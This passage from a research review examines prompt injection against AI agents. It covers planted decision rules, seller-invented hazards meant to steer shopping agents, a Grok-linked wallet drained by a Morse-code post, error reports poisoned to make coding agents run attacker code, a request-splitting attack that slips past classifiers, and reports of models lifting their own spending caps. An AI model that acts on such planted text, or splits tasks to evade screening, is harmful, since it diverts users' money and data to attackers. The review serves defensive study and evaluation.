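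Even the reduced version asked the model to reason step by step and attributed the new rule to the system's settings, and a detector could look for both features. A version with only the rule and no reasoning tested the effect of a changed rule most directly. It succeeded against Gemma 45.5% of the time on spam, 54.8% on toxic comments and 58.2% on reviews. On spam, that is only about 15 percentage points more than filler text achieved, although the filler was almost four times as long. So manipulation can work without a command, but much of this attack's success depended on features that a better detector might recognise.

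Claims without commands can also fail. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments said that a piece of code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

*Reasoning Hijacking* tested only mid-sized open models giving one-off verdicts, with no tools or other sources to consult. An agent that can look up the company's actual spam policy could discover that the planted rule is false.

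### Detectors tested on claims

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had authority to act, for instance under company policy. The other version made a neutral request, sometimes adding that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's Prompt Guard separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 with an AUC of 0.59, so neither did much better than guessing.

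The detectors read only the email, but whether the agent has authority to reply depends on what the user asked it to do.

In the same study, training against planted commands made a model more likely to reply to emails when the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign-70B, which had this training, replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, while the Llama model it is based on replied to 54.0%. But the rates for neutral emails were almost as high, at 85.1% and 49.8%, so the false claim of authority accounted for only a few percentage points. The models failed mostly because they did not respect the limits of the user's request.

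The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026). In *Beyond Instruction Override*, they built 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains software or settles disputes in an online marketplace. In each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and varied the reason the planted text gave for it. In one example, the order record allows a refund of $899.99 and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer can simply ask for the larger sum, cite an invented policy that adds repair costs, or state that the larger sum is the authorised total.

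Five models ran the cases with and without a detector from a defence called DRIFT. The detector is a language model that removes any text in tool results that appears to conflict with the user's request. The table gives average attack success rates.

| What the planted text targets | No defence | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | 21.2% | 5.4% |
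| Which actions are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The meaning of something observed | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, changed decision rules worked best, but the detector stopped most of them. It was much less effective against false facts and misreadings of what the agent had observed. On the two models that Zhang and colleagues analysed in more detail, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of these two kinds. This is probably because rules tend to read like requests, while false facts look like ordinary data. The argument about input checks therefore applies better to the note about the electricity supplier's account than to criteria manipulation, which is the case Liu and colleagues devised it for.

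Without a defense, changed rules also succeeded far less often than the 90% or more that Liu and colleagues measured on Gemma. One probable reason is that every user request in the Amazon cases either settled the decision or named the record or procedure that settles it, which gave the agent something to check the planted rule against.

### OpenAI and Google on screening inputs

OpenAI is sceptical of input checks. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares recent attacks to social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives a person instead of breaking into a computer. OpenAI says that recognising such an attack is as hard for a classifier as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore puts more weight on limiting what a misled agent can do.

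Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It said the recipient's assistant had full authority to process employee data and should submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees.

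That figure measures how often the agent complied, not how often a classifier missed the email. OpenAI says that input classifiers usually fail to catch such attacks, but gives no detection rates. The email also contained a command made to look routine, so a detector would have had more to find than in the electricity supplier's note.

The comparison with lie detection is still a good one, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more formal version. Suppose an agent receives a message that would look the same whether genuine or forged, and the agent can't find out which it is by checking anything else. It must then act on the message with the same probability p in both cases, so a forgery succeeds with probability p and the agent wrongly refuses a genuine message with probability 1 − p. An agent that stops 90% of these forgeries must also refuse 90% of the genuine messages that look like them.

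This result holds only for messages the agent can't tell apart. A phone call to the supplier or a list of earlier payees can supply the missing evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome still checks every page its agent sees for prompt injection. A classifier runs alongside the model that plans the agent's actions, and blocks actions based on content it judges to be a deliberate attempt to turn the model against the user's goal. Parker says the classifier can't flag everything and presents it as one of several layers of defense.

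OpenAI objects to relying on input checks alone, so the two companies disagree less than it might seem. The Amazon results support keeping a detector. DRIFT's detector reduced the overall attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, and agents with it still completed 98.0% of their tasks when there was no attack. A company that used it would stop a good share of attacks with little loss of usefulness, but would need another protection against false facts.

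### Product listings written for agents

In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) tested a way for sellers to influence agents that shop for people. It uses no commands and makes no false statements in the listing itself. The seller invents a substance and adds a line to the product description saying that the product is free of it. An agent that looks up the unfamiliar name finds web pages, planted by the seller, that link the substance to serious harm. To protect the user, the agent then prefers the one product described as free of it.

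The researchers gave eight commercial models lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, job adverts or holiday rentals. For jobs and rentals, the invented item was a contract term or an administrative procedure. One listing in each set carried the added line. The line alone had little effect. When a simulated web search also returned a planted article, the promoted item reached the top two more often:

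- for beauty products, 56% of the time, compared with 39% for the line alone;
- for job adverts, 50% compared with 40%;
- for supplements, 35% compared with 23%;
- for rentals, 46% compared with 41%, a difference within the margin of error.

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. The two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while GPT 5.4 often left the promoted item's rank unchanged or lowered it. When the article came before the listings, as part of the user's message, the promoted item reached the top two in 71% to 100% of runs. An outside seller could rarely arrange this placement, so Davidson and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound.

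The models almost never described the line or the article as manipulation. Davidson and colleagues had another model read 1,600 explanations from the runs with a search result, and it found such a description in only 2.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did this most often, in 6% to 10% of its explanations depending on the category. In one case, it called the article fabricated and promoted the product anyway. The models wrote these explanations on request, and they are not the models' private reasoning traces.

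When asked directly whether the article was genuine, seven of the eight models said it was fake in at least 98% of trials. But the test included no genuine articles, so a model that distrusted everything would have scored just as well, and the result doesn't show that reminding agents to check is enough. In a separate test, the models had to distinguish the names of invented substances and rules from real ones that had first become public in 2026. Their AUCs were between 0.56 and 0.71. This distinction matters because an agent that dismissed every unfamiliar name would also ignore warnings about real new hazards.

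### Where persuasion ends and attack begins

All advertising tries to influence decisions, but Davidson and colleagues distinguish claims that a reader can assess and reject from techniques that bypass the reader's judgement. They admit that this distinction is hard to make for agents, particularly when a seller tailors true information to the way a model weighs evidence. Existing rules offer little guidance. All 15 shopping, job and rental platforms they surveyed required sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, but none prohibited content designed to steer an AI agent.

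Zhang and colleagues consider planted text an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. They classify a false statement about something the source does have authority over as misinformation. For example, if the user asks an agent to set a refund according to the order record, a buyer who invents a refund policy is attacking the agent. If the user only wants to know why the buyer is asking for a refund, a false answer from the buyer is misinformation.

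This test handles criteria manipulation well. A spammer has no say in what counts as spam, even if the email proposes a new definition. The test also explains why a seller's argument can be acceptable in one case and an attack in another. Suppose a hotel claims in its listing that a quiet street matters more than a low price. The agent may consider this argument if the user asked for a pleasant place to stay. But if the user asked for the cheapest room, the hotel is trying to change a criterion the user has already set.

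The made-up substance is harder to classify because a seller is entitled to say what a product doesn't contain, and the user never specified who should decide which ingredients are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues excluded cases like this from their benchmark by requiring each user request to determine the decision or specify what determines it. But two people who independently reviewed the 111 cases originally designed for the benchmark disagreed on 15% of them about whether the request met this requirement.

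A detector also needs to know who the source is. The planted note about the bank account is clearly an attack by the test of authority, because only the electricity supplier may announce such a change. But an agent can apply the test only if it knows the supplier didn't send the note.

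## Why a properly authenticated action can still be the attacker's

The agent in the electricity bill example couldn't tell who had sent the note, but the bank could tell whose login came with the payment order. The bank checked who was acting and what they were allowed to do, and the attacker didn't need to interfere with either check.

### Four questions about one payment

Authentication shows who is acting, authorization shows whether they may perform the action, and integrity checks show whether anyone altered the message in transit. None of these shows whether the user wanted this particular action.

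| Question | Evidence in the attack | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication: who is acting? | The agent logs in with the credentials the user gave it | The user's agent |
| Authorization: may it do this? | The user lets the agent pay bills from this account | Yes |
| Integrity: did anyone alter the order? | The bank receives exactly what the agent sent | No |
| Intent: did the user want this? | The user wanted to pay the supplier, but the money goes to a stranger | No |

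The bank handles authentication, authorization and integrity correctly, but the payment is still wrong. The planted note would also pass an integrity check, because it reached the mailbox exactly as the attacker wrote it.

Stronger credentials don't help much, because they don't record what the user wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews what common credentials can prove. An API key proves only that the caller has the key. An OAuth token, which lets an application act for a user without the user's password, carries permissions such as "send email" but usually no recipient or purpose. Some tokens work only with a secret key, so a thief can't reuse them, but they don't show why the model chose a tool.

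Authenticating the note instead of the payment could catch the attack. If the electricity supplier signed all its emails, the agent could detect the forgery by checking the signature. But this works only for senders who sign their messages, and an agent reads plenty of text from people who don't.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Security researchers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. A program with legitimate authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from the software architect Norm Hardy, whose 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

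Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It stored usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

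Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics with its own permission and was supposed to write debugging output with the user's, but it could not specify which permission it was using when it opened a file. Checking the file name wouldn't have been a good fix, because somebody might have a legitimate reason to send output to the system directory, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever a new one appeared.

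Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. To overwrite the billing records, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

An agent with a bank login is in a similar position to the compiler. The agent uses the user's authority to act on information from other people, and the bank sees only the login. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes the problem as the unintended use of an authorized agent.

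The match is not exact, though. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack by two conditions, where R is the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource:

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee without access to the salary database asks an agent that has access to list everyone's pay. The electricity payment doesn't meet the definition, because the user is entitled to spend the money, but the author of the note isn't. A bank that compared the agent's permissions with the user's would find nothing wrong, and it can't know that a third person supplied the account number.

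The bigger difference is that an agent interprets free text, while the compiler received a file name in a fixed place and always treated it the same way. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions depend on wording and partly on chance, and that the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. Authority may also pass through several agents between the user and the tool.

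This makes Hardy's solution harder to apply. A user who says "pay the electricity bill" hasn't identified an account, so the agent has to find one in the mailbox. A bank could come close to a capability by letting the agent pay only payees the user has already saved. The account number in the note alone would then not let the agent pay anyone. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

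The deputy can also be a second agent. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could use planted text to exploit the way agents on ServiceNow's business platform discover and recruit one another. The agents carried out unauthorized actions even with protection features on. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug in the AI.

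### Three cases without stolen credentials

In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The wallet came from Bankr, a service that creates one for every X account that interacts with it. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's team as saying that a prompt injection got Grok to issue a transfer instruction, which Bankr then carried out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reported that nobody had compromised a private key.

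Bankr had identified the right account, since whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. Whether the transfer was authorized is less clear. It was within the wallet's permissions, but only because the attacker had first given the wallet a membership token that, according to BeInCrypto, enabled its full transfer powers.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack on coding agents demonstrated by Tenet Security. Developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their software. Anyone can submit a report with a key that Sentry documents as safe to publish. An attacker uses this key to send a false report, formatted to look like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent reads the report and runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

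Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and said it had confirmed the weakness at more than 100 real targets. It also found usable keys for 2,388 organisations, which were exposed but not necessarily breached. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The attacker doesn't need any passwords to start the attack, though the malicious code could then steal them.

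The closest case to the electricity bill is a test of the digital bank Bunq's AI assistant, which Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Their security company, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer account with planted text in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing attack. The bank's record of the transfer was accurate, as it contained exactly what the sender had typed. The attack didn't require the assistant to be able to move money, only to read the transactions the customer had asked about.

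### Harm from permitted steps in combination

Actions that are each allowed can cause harm in combination. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. An office assistant needs to do both, but together they can leak the file. An agent that combines someone's calendar, location and contacts may also work out a private relationship that none of them reveals alone.

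*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes an attack that exploits such combinations. The attacker is the requester, an employee or contractor with ordinary credentials who submits a single routine-sounding request, and nobody plants any text. A planning model splits the request into three subtasks for other agents, and classifiers screen each subtask before it runs.

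In one scenario, the employee asks for customer account data to sync continuously to a cloud reporting service so that the board can see live figures on personal devices. The planner's three steps are to extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with automatic updates. Each step is routine, but together they put personal data on an outside service without the data protection agreement that company policy requires.

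The researchers had a language model write the requests for 14 scenarios in finance, security and human resources. In ten of the scenarios (71%), the resulting plan broke company policy by the study's criteria. Requests the researchers wrote themselves succeeded in 44% of 16 scenarios. With a smaller planning model, attacks succeeded in only five of the 14 scenarios (36%). Ahad and colleagues conclude from this drop that better planners are more vulnerable, but the smaller model produced a plan in only nine scenarios, and five successes out of nine is not clearly different from ten out of 14.

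Ahad and colleagues summarise their result as every subtask passing six families of classifier. Their detailed figures are less tidy:

- Four classifiers flagged none of the 42 subtasks. Two of these four determined whether a plan counted as having evaded screening.
- WildGuard flagged 16 of the 42, or 38%, but it also flagged 29% of subtasks from harmless requests.
- Prompt Guard, which screened whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans and all eight harmless ones.

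So two of the classifiers did raise alarms, but they could hardly tell attacks from ordinary work.

The paper also argues that no improvement to a classifier that reads one subtask at a time could close the gap, but one of its own tests casts doubt on this. When the researchers asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it reported a violation in each of the 14 scenarios. A better check on individual steps might therefore catch some of these attacks.

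The proposed solution is to check the whole plan before any agent starts work. A language model reads the plan and must cite any policy clause the plan violates. Four fixed rules also track how data would move through the plan, such as from a bulk retrieval of records to an outside address. Together, these checks caught all ten successful attacks and flagged none of the eight harmless plans.

The detection score is perfect partly because an attack counted as successful only if the model checking the plan called it unsafe. In the remaining four scenarios, a second model judged that the plan broke policy while the checker was uncertain. If the second model was right, the checker missed four of 14 attacks, but the second model was prone to false alarms. The results from the fixed rules are better evidence because those rules weren't used to define success. On their own, they flagged nine of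 the ten successful attacks and none of the harmless plans.

Eight harmless plans is a small sample. A method that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight. The researchers recommend rejecting a plan automatically only when the checker rates it at least 85% likely to be unsafe. Four of the ten attacks reached that level, so a person would have to review the other six. The agents were simulated, and the method still needs to be tested on a working system.

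In these scenarios, the user wanted the result, so the test has to be whether the company wanted it. A tool that compared each subtask with the user's request approved every subtask in all 14 scenarios. This kind of comparison can't protect a company from its own users, although it does protect users from outsiders.

### What narrower permissions can establish

One reply is that agents have too much authority. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, argues that authority should narrow each time one program passes work to another, and that every action should carry proof of who authorized it. If an agent could do only what its task required, an attacker who manipulated it could do less.

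Restricting which tools an agent can use is not enough, since an agent that pays bills needs a payment tool. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, three toolkits for building agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's normal process changed the payout account to the attacker's.

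Mellafe Zuvic then routed the same call through a control program called ScopeGate, which refuses any call that uses an unlisted tool, names an account outside a verified list or exceeds a spending limit. It refused this call because the account wasn't on the list. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, such as misspelled tool names, and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that learned the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was not a number, so even a simple check can have flaws.

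The agent must not be able to change the list or the limit. A spending cap gives little protection if the agent can lift it, and most models did so in the tests that PYMNTS reported. Outsiders shouldn't be able to widen the permissions either, as the Grok case shows.

A list of verified payees would have stopped the electricity payment whatever the agent believed. It would also stop a payment to the supplier's real new account until someone updated the list, and that person might rely on the same sort of email. A payee's presence on the list shows that the user approved it at some point, but not that the user wants to pay it today. The list is also of little use when a task involves new people, such as answering enquiries from the public.

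### Credentials for a single task

A per-task credential expires quickly and covers only one task. Dantuluri and Sundi, of the security company VotalAI, built a program that issues and checks such credentials. Whenever one agent delegates work to another, the program creates a new signed token with narrower powers, tied to the receiving agent. The program checks every tool call itself, so a manipulated model can't approve its own request.

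A simulation ran 2,000 cases in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised agent with an ordinary broad credential could perform all 8,100, while one with a per-task token could perform 1.5 on average. The low figure follows largely from the design, because each token covered only the delegated job. The simulation used no language model. It showed that the program enforced the tokens' limits, but didn't test whether someone can set the right limits for a request in ordinary language.

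In the electricity bill example, suppose the token permits one payment of up to 100 euros within the next hour. The attacker can't empty the account, but the 84 euros still go to the wrong person. A token restricted to the supplier's real account would prevent this, provided the account number comes from somewhere other than the mailbox. If the agent requests the token after reading the note, the token will contain the attacker's account number.

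*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a four-agent pipeline that combines signed, task-bound tokens with a separately derived policy and a restricted environment for running actions. The separate policy matters because a token can enforce only the limits written into it.

### Signed statements of intent

A signed statement of intent is a record of the user's request, which the user signs before the agent starts work. Programs that handle the request later can verify that it came from the user and that nobody has altered it. This stops an attacker from inventing a request or rewriting the original one, including in a chain of agents where each passes on only a summary.

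The signature adds authentication and integrity to the request, but it doesn't interpret the request. "Pay this month's electricity bill" is compatible with a payment to either account. The user could sign a more exact statement, with the amount and account number, and the bank could compare the payment with it. Surapani and colleagues point to an existing extension of OAuth that can carry such details. But users delegate tasks partly to avoid looking up these details themselves. If the agent fills them in from the note and the user signs without noticing, the attacker's account number will have a valid signature. (The value of asking users to confirm actions is a separate question.)

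These measures would have helped more in some of the three 2026 cases than in others. A firm limit on transfers could have reduced the loss from the Grok wallet. Narrower privileges would have restricted what the malicious code could reach on a developer's machine, though a coding agent usually has to run some code. These measures would have done little for Bunq's customers, because the attack only required the assistant to read transactions and write a reply.

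Combinations of permitted steps are also hard to control with a separate credential for each action. In the customer data scenario, one agent could hold a credential to read the records and another a credential to publish a report, and both would be appropriate. To stop the leak, the system has to track the data's origin through to publication or look for unusual behaviour across the whole run. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such combinations as one of the main gaps in current systems.

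## When during a run the agent commits to the planted instruction

In the electricity bill example, the agent reads the planted note at the start of step 3, reasons about it and then calls the payment tool. If reading the note already determines the outcome, a monitor given the same text could in principle predict the wrong payment. But if the outcome depends on what the agent writes next, two runs with identical inputs can end differently, and a monitor given only the inputs can't tell them apart.

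This limits prediction more than screening. A filter can delete a suspicious email without knowing whether the agent would have followed it. But filters miss some planted text and flag a lot of harmless text, so a defender may prefer to let the agent read everything and step in only when a run starts to go wrong. The defender then needs to know how early such a run differs from a safe one.

### Rerunning from the moment of exposure

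Jia and colleagues measured this in AgentDojo without relying on any monitor. Language models choose each token partly at random, so an agent that starts twice from the same point can act differently. The researchers made use of this in five steps:

1. They ran an agent on an attacked task up to the exposure state, s, where the injection first appears in its context.
2. They replayed the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so that the inbox or bank account was exactly as before, and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original.
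3. They let the agent continue from there to the end of the task, with its tool calls taking effect in the simulation.
4. They repeated this from the same state, usually eight times for an agent without a reasoning trace and four times for one with a trace.
5. They recorded whether the agent complied with the injection in each rerun.

A rerun counted as compliant if the agent made a harmful call containing one of the attacker's details, such as an account number. This criterion is looser than AgentDojo's official check, so the researchers reported results for both. The figures below use the looser criterion unless noted.

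### The read-time share

Let p(s) be the chance that the agent complies when it starts from state s, and let ȳ be the compliance rate over all states. The read-time share is

V = Var_s[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ)).

The outcome is 1 if the agent complies and 0 if it doesn't, and the denominator is its total variance. The numerator is the part of that variance that comes from differences between states. The rest comes from differences between reruns of the same state, which the agent's inputs can't explain.

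Suppose there are ten exposure states and the agent complies in half of all reruns, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent always complies from five of the states and never from the other five, p(s) is either 1 or 0, its variance is also 0.25, and V = 1. A monitor that could identify the state could then predict every outcome. If the agent instead complies half of the time from every state, p(s) is always 0.5 and V = 0. Identifying the state would then not help predict the outcome, although the attack success rate is still 50%.

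An input monitor can still predict the outcome well when V is intermediate. If the agent complies 90% of the time from five states and 10% of the time from the rest, V is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, and a monitor could predict correctly nine times out of ten.

With only a few reruns per state, luck makes the states look more different than they are. Jia and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated V.

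### Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model that developers can run with or without reasoning. The injection was AgentDojo's standard attack, which presents the attacker's instruction as a message from the user.

| Environment | V without reasoning | V with reasoning | Attack success without | Attack success with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 0.91 | 0.66 | 60% | 38% |
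| Slack | 0.79 | 0.47 | 78% | 67% |
| Workspace | 0.88 | 0.46 | 8% | 6% |
| Travel | 0.90 | 0.35 | 49% | 44% |
| All four | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |

Without reasoning, the outcome was mostly settled once the agent had read the injection. With reasoning, V fell by 0.29 overall (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.38), and the official check showed a similar fall, from 0.89 to 0.57. The share of states from which some reruns complied and others resisted rose from 7% to 28%. The combined figure of 0.62 is higher than three of the four figures for individual environments because it also includes differences between environments, and the attack worked far more often in Slack than in the workspace.

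An agent without reasoning also leaves a monitor little time. In a related test, the agent read the attacker's instruction and carried it out in the same step in 29% of the banking runs where it complied and 66% of those in Slack. Some test setups appear to give earlier warning because they place the tool descriptions after the newest tool result. That early warning disappeared when Jia and colleagues used the normal order.

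Qwen3-8B uses different randomness settings with reasoning on, but these don't explain the fall in V, because applying them to the agent without reasoning barely changed V. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the fall either. On the banking tasks, the agent's reasoning was about equally long under three attack templates, yet V fell by 0.25 for the standard attack and by only 0.06 for one that openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

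Jia and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters most when the agent has to weigh a conflict. The standard attack makes it look as if the user has made two requests, whereas an open override gives the agent less to think about. The comparison between templates fits this explanation, but they didn't test it directly by varying the degree of conflict.

### Other models

The pattern depends on the model. On the banking tasks, V fell with reasoning from 0.81 to 0.64 for the larger Qwen3-14B and from 0.53 to 0.30 for Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small NVIDIA model. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.43 to 0.25, though the confidence interval for the drop just included zero. Even without reasoning, reading the injection determined only about half of the outcome for Nemotron and less than half for Gemini.

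A low V doesn't prove that the agent makes a considered decision later. SmolLM3-3B had a V of 0.25 both with and without reasoning, but it behaved erratically. In one run, it wrote that the planted request had nothing to do with its task, then transferred money to the attacker in its next call.

Models that rarely comply are hard to study in this way. DeepSeek-v4-flash complied in one of 120 reruns, so there was almost no variation to divide up. The same is probably true of the strongest current models under AgentDojo's standard attack. The results so far come mostly from small models on this one benchmark. All of the attacks contained an explicit instruction, so nobody has measured whether an agent accepts a false statement, like the note about the supplier's bank account, when it reads it or later.

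### Whether reasoning makes an agent safer

Reasoning reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B but raised it for two other models. On the banking tasks, Nemotron's rate rose from 6% to 51% and Gemini's from 44% to 66%.

Tests of Anthropic's models are mixed too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reported that on a Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the model used extended reasoning and 14.8% when it did not. Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests of Opus 4.6 did not show this increase. Anthropic wrote in the same document that reasoning had made earlier Claude models more robust, but Sonnet 4.5 was an exception in the computer-use test, where single attempts succeeded 41.8% of the time with extended reasoning and 19.0% without.

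The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares two newer models. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's extra injection detectors. Gray Swan had optimised the attacker on the same test scenarios.

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, first attacker | Opus 5 | 3.61% | 2.68% |
| Coding, first attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.15% | 0.30% |
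| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 84.94% | 90.93% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 4.86% | 2.25% |

Reasoning halved Sonnet 5's failures against the stronger coding attacker but slightly increased Opus 5's. The Opus 5 coding figures are harder to interpret because a safety classifier passed many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan's earlier "without thinking" results for Claude 5 models were wrong because a default setting had left reasoning on, so comparisons based on them are invalid. In the corrected data, reasoning helped both models in computer use, but its effect in coding depended on the model and the attacker.

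### Resampling from partial reasoning

Jia and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning at which the rest of the outcome is settled, which V doesn't locate. They took the states with mixed outcomes, cut each run's reasoning partway through, and had the agent continue from the cut four times. If all four continuations end the same way, the text before the cut has probably settled the outcome.

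Rerunning from a partial trace is an established way to study reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace can't show what influenced a decision, because the model could have written many others. The paper also found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling. Jia and colleagues avoided that problem by using only text the agent had written itself.

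Let q_b(f) be the share of continuations that comply when run b continues from fraction f of its reasoning. The determined share is

D(f) = Σ_s Var_b[q_b(f)] / Σ_s p(s)(1 − p(s)),

where the variance is taken over the runs from one state, and both sums cover the mixed states. Like V, the estimate includes a correction for the small number of samples. D(f) is 0 before any reasoning and would reach 1 if the text so far fully settled the outcome.

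If the agent complies half of the time from a single state, the variance within that state is 0.25. Suppose that 30% of the way through the reasoning, half of the runs have an 80% chance of complying and the other half a 20% chance. The variance of these chances is 0.3² = 0.09, so D(0.3) = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. Jia and colleagues measured the same value on the banking tasks. At that point, one outcome is clearly more likely in each run, but either is still possible.

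Reading the injection accounts for a share V of the variance, and the first fraction f of the reasoning accounts for a share D(f) of the remaining 1 − V, so together they account for V + (1 − V)D(f). For Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks, the total after 30% of the reasoning is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36 ≈ 0.78.

| Point in the run | D(f) | Share of all variance settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection read, no reasoning yet | 0 | 0.66 |
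| 30% of the reasoning | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.87 |

(The 50% total differs slightly from what the rounded inputs give.) The last 30% of the reasoning and the agent's later steps settle the remaining 13%. Many of the mixed runs would therefore still be undecided if a monitor intervened a third of the way through the reasoning.

D(f) rose in a similar way in Slack. For Qwen3-14B, it rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 between 30% and 50% of the reasoning, then to 0.66 by 70%. Each estimate is based on only 32 to 39 states, and Jia and colleagues added the experiment after seeing their first results. They cut the reasoning only in the step where the agent first read the injection, so they could have missed decisions that form over several steps, particularly in Slack, where agents often complied a few turns later.

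Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on every commercial model. Anthropic's API, for example, doesn't let developers supply the beginning of a response for Opus 4.6 to continue. V is easier to measure, since it requires only repeated runs from the same state.

### Gradual on average, possibly sudden in each run

D(f) is an average over more than a hundred runs, so it would rise smoothly even if every run switched suddenly, each at a different point. The decision may therefore be sudden within each run, although Jia and colleagues describe it as forming gradually. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found such sudden switches in models answering questions. The models typically moved from short-lived guesses to a stable answer in one step, well before their reasoning ended, and the later steps left the answer's probability unchanged.

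*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling on small reasoning models and found that sentences about planning or uncertainty influenced the answer more than those containing calculations or recalled facts. If the same holds for agents, the sentence in which an agent decides whose request to follow should have a particularly large effect on what it does.

Other research suggests that models often settle on an action before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used two models' internal activations to predict whether each model would call a tool. Predictions made just before the reasoning began had an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the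 new choice.

This conflicts less with the AgentDojo results than it might seem. The benchmarks contained different kinds of request, and in some cases no suitable tool was available. A predictor can score well by telling these cases apart, which means explaining differences between states. Those differences also accounted for most of the variance for Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but they can't explain why two reruns with identical inputs end differently. Such reruns differ only in the text the agent has generated since, so that text must account for the different outcomes.

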